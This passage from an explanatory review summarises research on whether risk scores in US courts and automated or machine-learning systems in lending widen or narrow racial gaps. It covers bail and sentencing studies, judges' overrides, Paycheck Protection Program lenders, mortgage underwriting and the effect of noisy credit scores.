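Judges responded to the scores. Stevenson and Doleac's 2019 working paper reports that nonviolent offenders who just qualified for a recommendation of diversion, meaning a sentence without jail or prison, were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who just missed it. Their sentences were about 23% shorter. But fewer than half of those recommended for diversion avoided jail or prison. Judges locked up more high scorers and fewer low scorers, so the overall incarceration rate stayed the same. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust fall in reoffending,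 and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

The result was disappointing partly because reoffending is hard to predict. Stevenson and Doleac built their own score and found that, even under ideal conditions, such predictions explained less than 3% of the variation in who reoffended. Another reason is that young people reoffend more, so youth raises the risk score, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. Adopting the score raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points and lengthened their sentences by 12%, both relative to older defendants. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increases would have been 15 points and 53%.

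Many of these overrides seem to reflect a disagreement about the purpose of sentencing, but a researcher who counted only reoffending would record them as mistakes.

The overrides did not favour Black defendants in the same way. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, summarising the published version, report that age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when judges would depart from the recommendation. The first three were associated with more lenient sentences, while being Black was associated with longer ones. Since Black defendants in US criminal data tend to be younger, leniency toward the young may have partly offset this.

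The 2019 working paper found no evidence that the score changed the racial gap in sentencing statewide, though its estimates could not rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' sentences relative to white defendants'. The gap widened in the courts where a low-risk label had the most influence. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were more lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants with the same score. This is weaker evidence than the statewide result because the researchers chose these courts by how strongly their judges responded, which leaves fewer cases and more room for chance.

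Strict adherence to the score would not clearly have helped Black defendants either. In the researchers' simulations, it might have slightly widened the racial gap, but that result depended on the method. The published version concludes that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for young people. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that reoffending would have risen slightly. That estimate assumes that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score, which can't be checked because reoffending is observed only among people who were released.

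Judges were allowed to use the sex offender score only to lengthen sentences, yet sentences and incarceration rates fell overall. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political cover for leniency. In interviews, many judges said that freeing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for them than jailing someone who would not have reoffended. Albright explains the Kentucky results similarly.

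### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Kentucky and Virginia introduced their scores through policy changes, so the estimates depend on how well the comparison groups show what would have happened without them. The trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, avoids this problem. Court employees calculated the Public Safety Assessment for every case but gave it to the judge only when the case number was even. A clerk assigned the numbers in order, and prosecutors could not see which number was coming next.

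In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), Imai, Jiang and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial's first year and followed each person for two years. The assessment rated the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime from 1 to 6, and flagged a raised risk of violence. If both ratings were 4 or lower and there was no flag, it recommended a signature bond, a promise to return to court that requires no payment. Otherwise it recommended cash bail.

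The score barely changed the judge's decisions. About 75% of defendants received a signature bond whether or not the judge had seen the score. Readers can estimate the raw racial gap from the case counts.

| Defendants given a signature bond | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| White | 380 of 496 (76.6%) | 380 of 507 (75.0%) |
| Non-white | 325 of 447 (72.7%) | 325 of 441 (73.7%) |
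| Raw gap | 3.9 points | 1.3 points |

The gap was smaller when the judge had the score, but chance could easily explain the difference. With this many cases, the margin of error on the change is about 8 points either way, so the true effect could be anything from a narrowing of about 10 points to a widening of about 5. For comparison, the entire raw gap among New York judges was about 7 points. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the trial reasonably powered. That may be fair for the overall effect on decisions, but detecting a change in the gap between two groups takes many more cases.

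Imai and colleagues also tested whether the score changed how the judge treated people who would have behaved alike under each possible bail decision, a comparison close to the conditional gap. They found no substantial change in the existing bias against non-white men. They did find tentative signs that the score made the judge more lenient toward women and stricter with men who scored as risky. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the later analysis by Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judge's error rates, including across race and gender.

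The score's small effect is unsurprising, because it summarises age and criminal history, which the judge could already see, and the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident. The judge followed about 70% of the recommendations, but would have made many of the same decisions without them.

It is also unclear whether the county would have done better by following the score. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the recommendations alone would have led to more errors than the judge made, mostly by imposing cash bail too often. Imai and colleagues likewise judged the recommendations too severe, unless a new crime is considered much worse than an unnecessarily harsh decision. This is partly a criticism of the thresholds officials set. A county could keep the same ratings and recommend cash bail only for people rated 6, which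 would make the advice more lenient without changing the predictions.

### When judges override a score, who is right?

A judge may override a score to release more or fewer people overall, or because the judge disagrees about which people are risky. Only the second kind of override tests the judge's predictive skill. Angelova and colleagues separate the two by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. They studied a large mid-Atlantic city that was among the first in the United States to adopt a bail risk score.

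Suppose a judge releases 80% of defendants, and 18% of those released misbehave. The researchers set the algorithm's cut-off so that it would also release 80%. They then estimate what share of the people below that cut-off would misbehave if all of them were released. Because judges jailed some of those people, the estimate relies on the same kind of extrapolation across judges as in the New York studies and has the same uncertainty. If the estimate is 15%, the judge's overrides have raised the misconduct rate by 3 percentage points.

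Angelova and colleagues found that judges' overrides of the algorithm raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 10% of the judges did better than the algorithm and 90% did worse. Nearly 70% of the judges would have had less misconduct if they had overridden it at random.

The better judges' use of information that the algorithm did not have seems to have set them apart from the others. They did not override the algorithm more often, or at different risk scores, or for defendants who looked different on paper. They also had similar demographics, politics and years of experience, although they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

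To test this, the researchers trained a new model to predict the judges' release decisions from the recorded facts. The model imitates a judge without the information the judge got from outside the record. The better judges outperformed the model's imitation of them, so the extra information must have helped them. The other judges did worse than their imitations, so they would have made better decisions by sticking to their own usual pattern.

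Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe how the better judges differed from the weaker ones. The better judges were less likely to release people with aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The weaker judges more often jailed people with an out-of-state address, which was a poor predictor of misconduct. They also overreacted to recent events. Just after hearing a case in which an unrelated defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they became more likely to jail low-risk people. The better judges largely ignored such cases.

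The study covered only 62 judges, so the top 10% is about six people. Six judges are enough to show that some can improve on a score, but too few to say with much confidence how to recognise them.

These results concern accuracy, but a judge who accepts more misconduct in order to treat racial groups more equally isn't necessarily unskilled. Angelova and colleagues checked for this trade-off in their 2022 working paper and found the opposite. Compared with the algorithm at the same release rate, the less accurate judges widened the conditional gap between white and non-white defendants, while the more accurate judges generally narrowed it without closing it. The abstract of the 2025 published version keeps the claim that the best 10% of judges outperform the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

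This result can be consistent with the New York estimates, where the simulated algorithm probably had a larger conditional gap than the judges. The cities and algorithms differ, and the judges in the mid-Atlantic city had already seen the score when they decided. Angelova and colleagues show that most overrides made that city's decisions less accurate and less equal than the score alone would have been. Because they have no comparison with judges who worked without the score, they don't show whether adopting it made decisions more equal than before.

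The findings on accuracy also conflict less with Dane County's than they appear to. The Dane County researchers compared the judge's decisions with the recommendations as officials had written them, including their strict thresholds. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the algorithm's threshold to match each judge. An algorithm can rank defendants well and still give bad advice if its threshold is too strict or too lenient.

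### How strong is the evidence as a whole?

*Disparate Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments* (Lawson, Narkewicz and Vincent, 2024) reviewed 21 articles, all from the United States, on how risk scores affected racial and ethnic gaps in legal decisions. Sixteen concerned decisions before trial or a plea. Ten of the 21 found no effect on the gap, eight found that it narrowed, and three found that a score harmed one group. In one of those three, white probationers received longer sentences than Black probationers with similarly low scores.

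A 2020 study by Sloan is one of the more encouraging. Non-white and Hispanic defendants had been 40% more likely than white defendants to stay in jail before trial, and that gap shrank after the courts in the study adopted a risk score.

The tally makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Two of the eight favourable articles simulated what would have happened if officials had followed a score. Three of the 21 examined a wider programme of juvenile detention reform, so the rest of the programme may explain their results as much as the score does. The Virginia working paper counts as one of the three harmful results, although it found no statewide effect on the racial gap. A finding of no effect may mean only that the study was too small, as the Dane County figures illustrate.

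Lawson and colleagues rated six articles as strong, seven as moderate and eight as weak. Both articles that reported harm to Black defendants were rated weak. Of the five strong articles that found no harm, only two compared decisions before and after a court adopted a score. Many of the studies did not record how many eligible people had never received a score, and some courts seem to have chosen which people to assess.

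Desmarais, Monahan and Austin (2022) argue in *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* that there is little scientific evidence that scores worsen racial disparities before trial. The review by Lawson and colleagues supports this, but it is not fully independent, because Desmarais and Monahan led the grant that paid for it. Finding little evidence of harm also doesn't show that scores are harmless. The results from Kentucky and from Virginia's most responsive courts give some reason to think that racial gaps can widen when judges use the same score differently.

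The evidence that scores reduce detention is somewhat more consistent than the evidence that they narrow racial gaps. Lawson and colleagues describe a 2019 review by Viljoen and colleagues, which found six articles on the use of jail, prison and other secure placements. In five of them, fewer people from minority groups were placed there after a court adopted a score. The numbers fell more for minority groups than for white people in only two.

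## Did automated lenders serve minority borrowers better than loan officers?

Courts that use risk scores still leave the decision to a judge, but lenders often let software handle an application from start to finish. The clearest evidence of how this affects racial gaps comes from an emergency loan programme in which lenders had almost no money at risk.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US government's Paycheck Protection Program sent about $800 billion to small businesses through private lenders. A business could borrow 2.5 times its monthly payroll on fixed terms, and the government covered the whole loss if the business did not repay. Lenders therefore had no reason to treat an owner's race as a sign of credit risk, the usual basis for statistical discrimination in lending. But they did have to choose whom to serve, because some received at least 100 times their normal number of applications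 and the first round of money ran out in two weeks. The government gave them no specific guidance on whom to put first.

*Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) studied 4.2 million of these loans. Only some records gave the owner's race, so the researchers predicted it from facts such as the owner's name and location. In a test sample, 84% of the owners they predicted to be Black had described themselves as Black. A loan officer could also have guessed the owner's race from the name, or from the colour copy of a driving licence that every applicant had to send.

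### Which lenders served Black-owned businesses?

Fintech lenders, which lend online through largely automated systems, made 17.4% of the loans in the study but 53.6% of those to Black-owned businesses.

| Type of lender | Share of its loans that went to Black-owned businesses | Average loan |
|---|---|---|
| Small banks | 3.3% | $88,000 |
| Medium-sized banks | 4.1% | $143,000 |
| Large banks | 5.3% | $147,000 |
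| Four largest banks | 6.2% | $80,000 |
| Credit unions | 9.7% | $45,000 |
| Fintech lenders | 26.5% | $31,000 |

Larger banks made a higher share of their loans to Black-owned businesses than smaller banks did, and they had automated more of their work. But credit unions lent to Black-owned businesses more often than the four largest banks did, so automation is probably not the only difference that matters.

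Automation might help Black-owned businesses by making small loans worth a lender's time. Lenders earned a fee of 5% on any loan up to $350,000, so they earned about $1,200 on the average loan to a Black-owned business (about $24,000) and about $5,500 on the average loan to a white-owned business (about $110,000). A bank that processed applications by hand had good reason to start with the larger ones. Automated lenders took applications online, so they could also reach businesses in areas with few bank branches. And software left fewer decisions to employees who might discriminate.

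Black-owned businesses were 39.7 percentage points more likely than other businesses to get their loan from a fintech lender. Fintech lenders tended to join the programme late, but the difference was still 26 points among loans approved in the same week. It fell to 12.1 points with further controls for loan size, zip code, industry and type of business. Loan size and location explain much of the difference. The rest is hard to interpret, because fintech lenders and small local banks differ in many ways besides automation.

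### What changed when banks automated

Twenty small and medium-sized banks automated their loan processing during the programme. Some used Biz2Credit, whose software checked documents, screened for fraud and decided whether an application met the rules. Their customers still applied through the same bank website.

The share of these banks' loans that went to Black-owned businesses rose from 4.4% before automation to 12% afterwards. Lending to Black-owned businesses was rising across the programme, so Howell and colleagues compared these banks with nearly 4,000 others of a similar type that did not automate. The two groups had followed similar trends before the change. After it, the share rose by 6 percentage points more at the banks that automated.

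With controls for loan size, location and other business characteristics, the rise was 4.3 points, so those factors account for a little under a third of the effect. Less discrimination could explain some of the remainder, but the study can't separate that from the effect of shorter queues, which automation also brought. If a bank can process every application it receives, nobody has to decide who goes first, and a biased employee has less power. A bank that hired enough extra staff might have seen some of the same improvement.

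The estimate also comes from only 20 banks, and those banks chose to automate. Its standard error of 0.3 points accounts for similarities among loans in the same zip code but not among loans from the same bank, so the estimate is probably less precise than it looks.

To look for discrimination more directly, Howell and colleagues used six local measures of racial segregation or hostility toward Black people, including tests of implicit bias and the frequency of racist Google searches. Automation raised lending to Black-owned businesses more in places with higher scores, and this pattern was clear for four of the six measures. Where implicit bias was one standard deviation higher, the effect was about 20% larger. The strongest link was with residential segregation, which may reflect much besides the attitudes of today's bank staff. Still, if automation helped only by making small loans cheaper,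 local hostility should make no difference.

None of this shows that software judges credit risk more fairly than a loan officer does. These systems read payroll records and checked eligibility. They did not need to predict who would repay, so they had no biased lending history to learn from.

### Did Black owners simply prefer online lenders?

Loan records show which lender made each loan, but not where people applied. If Black owners preferred fintech lenders, or expected banks to turn them away, the table of lenders would look much the same even if every bank treated its applicants equally. This is less of a problem for the study of the 20 banks, which compares each bank's lending before and after it automated.

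Howell and colleagues answered this question for the other lenders using 278,404 applications made through Lendio, an online marketplace. Lendio checked that each application was complete and forwarded it to one or two lenders, which the applicant could not choose. Lendio's executives said the company picked lenders at random after accounting for loan size, location and each lender's capacity.

| Lendio sent the application only to | Black-owned businesses' chance of a loan from that lender, compared with similar businesses | Their chance of getting no loan from anyone |
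|---|---|---|
| Fintech lenders | No difference | 0.6 points higher |
| Conventional lenders | 3.9 points lower | 5.8 points higher |
| Small banks | 5.6 points lower | 6.8 points higher |

This comes close to measuring a conditional gap. Lenders had no default risk to weigh, so two eligible businesses of the same size and type should have had the same chance of getting a loan. Fintech lenders achieved equality even though they funded only about 24% of the applications that went exclusively to them, while conventional lenders funded about 32% of theirs.

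Howell and colleagues accept that preference may still explain part of the overall pattern. Owners who use an online marketplace may also differ from those who walk into a branch. But the Lendio results show that which lender received an application affected whether a Black-owned business got any money.

The researchers also checked whether banks were serving existing customers first. Banks did favour their own customers, but this didn't explain the racial difference, which came from businesses that borrowed from a bank other than their own. Differences in revenue and fraud rates didn't explain it either. One of the five researchers works for Ocrolus, a company that processes loan documents for fintech lenders and supplied the bank statements for the check on existing customers.

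### Mortgage lenders compared with race-blind software

In ordinary lending, where default matters, the evidence for automation is weaker. Most US mortgage lenders run applications through underwriting software from Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, two government-controlled companies that buy mortgages, or from the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insures them. The software predicts default and checks eligibility without using race or neighbourhood. It recommends a decision to a human underwriter, who can override it.

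*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) compares the software's recommendations with lenders' decisions on nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between each group's rejection rate and that of white applicants.

| Rejection gap with white applicants | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
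| Lenders, raw gap | 9.1 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Software, raw gap | 8.5 | 2.0 | −0.4 |
| Lenders, among applicants with the same recommendation | 4.3 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Lenders, after also controlling for recorded finances | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Software, after controlling for recorded finances | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

Following the software every time would have narrowed the raw gap in rejection rates between Black and white applicants by only about half a percentage point. Black applicants had credit scores about 40 points lower on average and borrowed more relative to their income and the value of the home, all of which made the software more likely to reject them. Lenders rejected 18% of Black applicants and 8% of white applicants, while the software would have rejected 14% and 5%. Some of the extra approvals would have failed later, though, for example because the home was worth less than expected.

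The 2-point residual gap may not all be lender bias. The last row of the table shows that software blind to race still rejects Black applicants 1.5 points more often than white applicants with the same recorded finances. The software must be using information the researchers didn't have, such as savings, and lenders may be using it too.

To test this, Bhutta and colleagues measured how strict each of the 100 largest lenders was with white applicants. The strictest lenders also had the largest residual gaps for minority applicants, while the gaps at the most lenient were close to zero. One would expect this pattern if minority applicants more often fell short on some unrecorded requirement. The researchers also checked whether riskier borrowers had gone to the strict lenders, but those lenders' applicants looked no riskier. The test can't rule out bias, because a lender that rejects few people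 has few opportunities to discriminate. In the abstract of the version published in the *Journal of Finance*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025) likewise conclude that unobserved risk explains at least part of the residual gap.

Even if bias caused the whole 2-point gap, ending that bias would have left most of the raw gap in place. It would have prevented about 13,500 rejections among the 676,000 Black applicants in the data.

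But these lenders aren't a true human baseline, because their underwriters had already seen the software's advice. In a 1996 study of mortgage lending in Boston, Alicia Munnell and colleagues found that Black and Hispanic applicants faced a residual gap of about 8 points in the early 1990s, before automated underwriting was widespread. Bhutta and colleagues attribute the fall since then mainly to better compliance with fair-lending law. Software may have helped lenders comply, but a comparison of two periods can't show how much.

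Lenders that automated more of the process did no better. The residual gap for Black applicants was about 3.9 points at fintech mortgage lenders, compared with 2 points at the others. Bhutta and colleagues also found slightly larger residual gaps in areas with more racist Google searches, but the race-blind software showed the same pattern. Differences in applicants' finances can therefore produce a link between local hostility and rejections. That explanation is much less plausible for the Paycheck Protection Program, where lenders bore no credit risk.

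Loan staff also affect borrowers in ways that rejection rates don't measure. In survey data that Bhutta and colleagues analysed, Black borrowers were more likely than similar white borrowers to report a delayed closing and far more likely to have had to redo paperwork because of processing delays. Automation could remove some of those delays, but it could also make the process harder for applicants who need a person's help with the forms.

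### Prices at online mortgage lenders

Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, found a larger problem in the interest rates borrowers pay. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guarantee the loans they buy and charge for the risk according to a grid based mainly on credit score and loan size relative to home value. Because the guarantee protects the lender against default, two borrowers in the same cell of the grid should pay about the same rate. Black and Latino borrowers paid more than others in the same cell, and the researchers estimated the extra cost at over $450 million a year across these loans and FHA loans.

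Fintech and other lenders had similar racial gaps in interest rates on loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but fintech lenders had smaller gaps on FHA loans issued from 2009 to 2015 and on FHA refinancing loans in 2018 and 2019. The team's 2019 working paper was more favourable to fintech lenders, reporting that they discriminated about 40% less than face-to-face lenders on price and not at all in rejecting applicants. It also suggested that lenders might be charging more to borrowers who were less likely to shop around. Software can do that as easily as a loan officer can, even if it doesn't record borrowers' race.

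The two teams disagree about rejections partly because they had different data. Bartlett and colleagues estimated gaps of 7 to 10 points, but according to Bhutta and colleagues, those estimates did not control for credit scores and other important applicant information. The teams also differed on the legal question, with Bhutta and colleagues looking for disparate treatment and Bartlett and colleagues for disparate impact. If a lender requires every applicant to have more savings than the risk justifies, that would count as discrimination only under disparate impact. Bhutta and colleagues acknowledge that some lenders' extra requirements may be hard to justify when the government carries most of the risk, though they also find that stricter lenders had fewer late payments.

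Estimates of the price gap vary too. Bhutta and colleagues found that Black and Hispanic borrowers paid only $1 to $2 a month in unexplained extra interest on a $200,000 loan, plus $40 to $80 in upfront fees. Comparing interest rates alone can mislead, since borrowers can pay more upfront for a lower rate. A study by an economist at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a US bank regulator, counted both interest and upfront costs. It found that Black borrowers paid $1,583 more than similar white borrowers over the life of a conventional $200,000 purchase loan, and $542 more on an FHA loan, according to CU Times' *Expanded HMDA Data Shows Racial Disparities Persist in Mortgage Lending* (2022). The study also found unexplained gaps in rejection rates of 2 to 3 percentage points for Black and Hispanic applicants, close to the figures from Bhutta and colleagues.

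### Where loan decisions had more room to improve

Automation can help more where the people it replaces make large mistakes. *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie et al., 2021) describes one such case, at a high-cost lender in the United Kingdom. The company assigned applications to loan examiners almost at random, so the researchers could use the same kind of test as the Miami and Philadelphia bail study, with profit in place of misconduct. Among applicants who were only just approved, immigrants and older people brought in more long-run profit than others, so examiners had been holding them to a tougher standard.

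The difference disappeared when the researchers used the short-term measure by which the company judged its examiners. The examiners seem to have been doing what the company rewarded. In a simulation, a machine-learning rule that predicted long-run profit raised profits and removed the bias. But much of that gain may come from changing the goal. The company could have changed how it rewarded its examiners, and an algorithm trained on the short-term measure might have repeated their mistakes.

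Mistaken beliefs can have a similar effect. *How Costly Are Cultural Biases?* (D'Acunto and colleagues, 2022) studied an Indian website where individuals lend to one another, comparing the loans people chose themselves with those they made when an automated tool suggested borrowers. When lenders chose for themselves, they favoured borrowers from their own religious or social group. Default rates on loans to the favoured group were about 8% higher than with the tool, and returns were 7.3 percentage points lower. Lenders rarely overrode the tool when it matched them with someone from a group they had avoided, which suggests that they had misjudged these borrowers more than they disliked them. Comparing the same lenders with and without the tool avoids the problem that different kinds of borrower choose different lenders, but people who agree to use such a tool may be less prejudiced than those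 who refuse.

### Automated car loans in a crisis

Software trained on past loans can also lose its advantage when conditions change. Khoei (2025, *When Models Fail*) studied US car lenders that use both automated and human underwriting. The study compared borrowers on either side of credit score cut-offs above which a lender is more likely to let software handle the application. Each comparison is within one lender, so borrowers' choice of lender can't explain the result.

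Near these cut-offs, loans approved by software and loans approved by people defaulted at similar rates before the pandemic. After it began, defaults on automated loans rose relative to defaults on loans approved by people. Human underwriters had responded by making smaller, shorter loans, while the software had not adapted. Khoei also cites a randomised experiment by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2024), in which algorithmic underwriting produced higher profits and fewer defaults than human underwriting, mostly among borrowers with lower credit scores.

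In a separate comparison between lenders, Khoei found that the extra defaults at fully automated lenders were concentrated among borrowers with lower incomes and credit scores, whose interest rates also rose the most. If car borrowers resemble mortgage applicants, Black and Hispanic borrowers are over-represented in that group. Automated lenders may have kept lending to them when human underwriters were lending less, but at higher interest rates and with a greater risk of default.

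## Can a more accurate credit model widen the gap?

When software already makes the lending decision, there is no loan officer's prejudice left to remove. A lender can still replace a simple statistical model with a more accurate one, but this may help some groups of borrowers more than others.

The traditional model is logistic regression, which gives each fact about a borrower a fixed weight and converts the total into a chance of default. Ten extra points of credit score reduce the predicted odds of default by the same proportion whatever the borrower's income or deposit. Machine-learning models, such as the boosted trees in the New York bail studies, let the importance of one fact depend on the others.

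### Who gains when predictions improve?

More accurate predictions are usually more spread out. Suppose a simple model gives 100 borrowers the same 10% chance of default. A better model finds that 60 of them have a 5% chance and the other 40 have a 17.5% chance. The average is still 10%, but 60 people now look safer and 40 look riskier. A group tends to gain if most of its members are among the 60.

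In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) studied which groups would gain from a more accurate model, using nearly 10 million US mortgages issued between 2009 and 2013. They predicted serious default with logistic regression and then with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. About 65% of white and Asian borrowers had a lower predicted risk under the random forest than under logistic regression, compared with about 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers, according to the team's summary for the economics website VoxEU.

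The researchers then simulated how competing lenders would use the predictions. Machine learning widened the differences in interest rates between and within racial groups, but it helped disadvantaged groups get approved. A likely explanation is that a simple model rejects many Black and Hispanic applicants as too risky at any interest rate. A more accurate model can identify some who are safe enough to approve, though often at a high rate. It can also give lower rates to many white borrowers who would have been approved anyway.

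The gap in interest rates can widen without the conditional gap widening. If the simple model underestimated some borrowers' risk, lenders using a better model have a reason to charge them more. Fuster and colleagues compared predicted risks and prices across groups but did not measure the conditional gap. Their data cover only mortgages that lenders had approved, so the results for rejected applicants are extrapolated.

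### Did the model work out borrowers' race?

One reason machine learning could affect racial groups differently is that it is more flexible than logistic regression. For example, a small deposit might matter little for a borrower with an excellent credit score but a lot for one with a poor score. Logistic regression misses that pattern unless its designer adds it by hand. If one group has more borrowers with both a small deposit and a poor score, a model that captures the pattern will raise that group's predicted risk.

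The other possible reason is that the model infers race from permitted facts, such as income, loan size and location. Fuster and colleagues call this triangulation. It would allow statistical discrimination even though the model has no data on race.

To separate the effect of the random forest's flexibility from the effect of its inferring race, the researchers added race to the simple model, a logistic regression. If the random forest had changed the predictions mainly by inferring race, this should have produced most of the same changes. It did not, so the researchers attribute the wider gap in interest rates mainly to flexibility. The exact split depends on whether they change the model or add race first, but the broad conclusion holds in either order.

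The random forest mostly captured real relationships between ordinary financial facts and default, so a regulator could not expect to prevent most of this effect by removing variables that stand in for race.

### Why noisy scores cost good borrowers

Even a flexible model can use only the information it has, and some people's credit files contain very little.

Suppose every borrower has a true reliability rating, but the bank sees only a score, which equals that rating plus random error. The true ratings average 600 with a standard deviation of 50, both among people with long credit files and among people with short ones. The error has a standard deviation of 25 for long files and 50 for short files.

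An unusually high score may be partly luck, so a careful bank adjusts it toward the average:

estimate = average + w × (score − average), where w = S² / (S² + N²)

Here S is the standard deviation of the true ratings and N is the standard deviation of the error. The weight w is 0.8 for long files and 0.5 for short ones. If two applicants both score 660, the bank estimates 648 for the one with a long file and 630 for the one with a short file. A bank that requires an estimate of at least 640 approves the first and rejects the second.

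An applicant with a long file needs an original score of 650, and one with a short file needs 680. Among people whose true rating is 660, the bank approves 65.5% of those with long files but only 34.5% of those with short files. The bank has made the best use of its information but still rejects many good borrowers.

Noise has this effect on overall approval rates because the bank is selective. If the cut-off were 560, which is below average, the adjustment would lift some weak applicants over it, and the bank would approve 87% of all applicants with short files and 81% of those with long ones.

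### How much of the approval gap comes from noise?

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, used data on 50 million US consumers to test whether a widely used credit score, VantageScore 3.0, is noisier for minority and low-income mortgage applicants. Rejected applicants have no new mortgage to default on, but most have a credit card or another loan, so the researchers checked whether applicants fell at least 90 days behind on their other debts within two years.

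This is a useful but imperfect substitute for mortgage default. Among approved applicants, 42% of those who fell that far behind on other debts also fell behind on their mortgage, compared with 4% of the rest. But nearly two-thirds of the people who fell behind on their mortgage had not fallen that far behind on other debts.

The researchers measured accuracy with the AUC, which is the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen person who won't default as safer than a randomly chosen person who will. A coin toss would get 0.5, and a score that always ranked them correctly would get 1. VantageScore's AUC was 0.863 for non-minority applicants and 0.805 for minority applicants. It was 0.787 for the lowest-income quarter of applicants and 0.868 for everyone else.

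Blattner and Nelson then built their own models to see whether better statistics would close the gap. The table gives the AUC in the sample they used to test these models, where VantageScore did slightly worse.

| Model | Non-minority | Minority | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| VantageScore 3.0 | 0.829 | 0.774 | 0.055 |
| Logistic regression | 0.835 | 0.786 | 0.049 |
| Boosted trees | 0.887 | 0.840 | 0.047 |
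| Boosted trees, a separate model for each group | 0.887 | 0.839 | 0.048 |

Boosted trees were more accurate than logistic regression for both groups, but the gap barely changed. Fitting a separate model for each group, which US law bars lenders from doing by race, didn't help either. So the main problem was the information in the files.

Scores are less accurate for people with thin files, which record few accounts or a short history. The AUC was 0.72 for applicants with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14. By the researchers' definition, 43% of minority applicants had thin files, compared with 30% of other applicants. Scores were also worse at ranking people who had already defaulted, and 53% of minority applicants had a serious default on file, compared with 32% of others.

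These differences, together with whether a file included a mortgage, explained 46% of the accuracy gap between minority and non-minority applicants. Most of the remaining gap was among people who had never defaulted. Blattner and Nelson suggest that minority borrowers' incomes may be less stable, which would make a first default harder to predict.

To estimate the effect on lending, they fitted a model of a lender that combines the credit score with other information. In this model, the noise in minority applicants' scores has a standard deviation 2.2 times as large as the noise in other applicants' scores. The table compares actual lending, as the model represents it, with two simulated changes. A wrongful refusal means rejecting someone the lender would have approved if it had known their true risk.

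| | Approved, non-minority | Approved, minority | Wrongful refusal rate, non-minority | Wrongful refusal rate, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual lending | 54.5% | 37.4% | 3.2% | 9.7% |
| Scores equally precise for both groups | 54.5% | 45.4% | 2.7% | 6.0% |
| Credit score only, no other information | 53.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% | 14.0% |

Making the scores equally precise would cut the raw gap in approvals from 17.1 points to 9.1, so noise accounts for about half of that gap. Equal precision would also halve the gap in wrongful refusals, which is close to a conditional gap, although it compares people by true risk instead of actual outcome.

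If lenders automated by relying on the credit score alone, the raw gap would narrow slightly, to 16.2 points, but the gap in wrongful refusals would grow from 6.5 points to 10.1 (last row). Income, home equity and the other factors lenders consider seem to help them recognise good minority borrowers whom the score misses.

The estimate of one half comes from a model that assumes perfect competition and lenders who know how noisy each group's scores are. It also doesn't apply to low-income applicants. Equally precise scores would raise their approval rate only from 35.7% to 36.5%. Lenders would approve fewer bad risks in this group, but the wrongful refusal rate would rise from 6.2% to 8.6%. The low-income estimates are less reliable because the researchers used an upcoming regulatory exam to identify borrowers on the margin of approval, and the exam had a weaker effect on lending to this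 group.

### When does extra data help?

If thin files are the problem, lenders could use other data, such as bank transactions or rent payments. Whether this narrows the gap depends on whose scores become more precise. In the invented example, suppose the new data halve the standard deviation of the error for one group or both. The table shows the share of people with a true rating of 660 whom the bank would approve.

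| Whose error is halved | Long files | Short files | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 65.5% | 34.5% | 31 points |
| Long files only | 91.9% | 34.5% | 57 points |
| Short files only | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |
| Both | 91.9% | 65.5% | 26 points |

All three changes make the bank's predictions more accurate overall, but one of them nearly doubles the gap. Greater accuracy narrows a conditional gap only if the new information helps the lender recognise the disadvantaged group's reliable borrowers, and if that improvement is large enough to keep up with any improvement for everyone else.

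New data don't always narrow the accuracy gap. Payday lenders, which make small, expensive short-term loans, often don't report to the main credit bureaus. When Blattner and Nelson added payday loan records to their models, the gap did not shrink.

Bank-account data look more promising, because they show a person's income, savings and spending even if the person has never borrowed. Zhao and Cochran (2025) tested such data in *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, using credit accounts that US consumers opened in 2018 and 2019. The non-profit FinRegLab published the study, and two large lenders, JPMorgan Chase and Capital One, supported it. The table gives the AUC for each model.

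| Model and data | Black and Hispanic | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, credit file | 0.846 | 0.870 | 0.024 |
| Logistic regression, credit file and bank data | 0.848 | 0.874 | 0.026 |
| Machine learning, credit file | 0.871 | 0.885 | 0.014 |
| Machine learning, credit file and bank data | 0.874 | 0.886 | 0.012 |

Bank data slightly improved accuracy for both groups. The data narrowed the gap with machine learning and widened it a little with logistic regression, but differences of 0.002 are too small to say much about either effect. Using machine learning had a larger effect, cutting the gap by about 40%.

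Blattner and Nelson found almost no such narrowing, perhaps because they studied a different population. Their sample included rejected mortgage applicants, whereas everyone in Zhao and Cochran's sample had obtained credit, and 87% had incomes above $51,000. A more accurate model can raise a person's predicted risk, so the larger accuracy gain for Black and Hispanic borrowers doesn't contradict Fuster and colleagues' findings.

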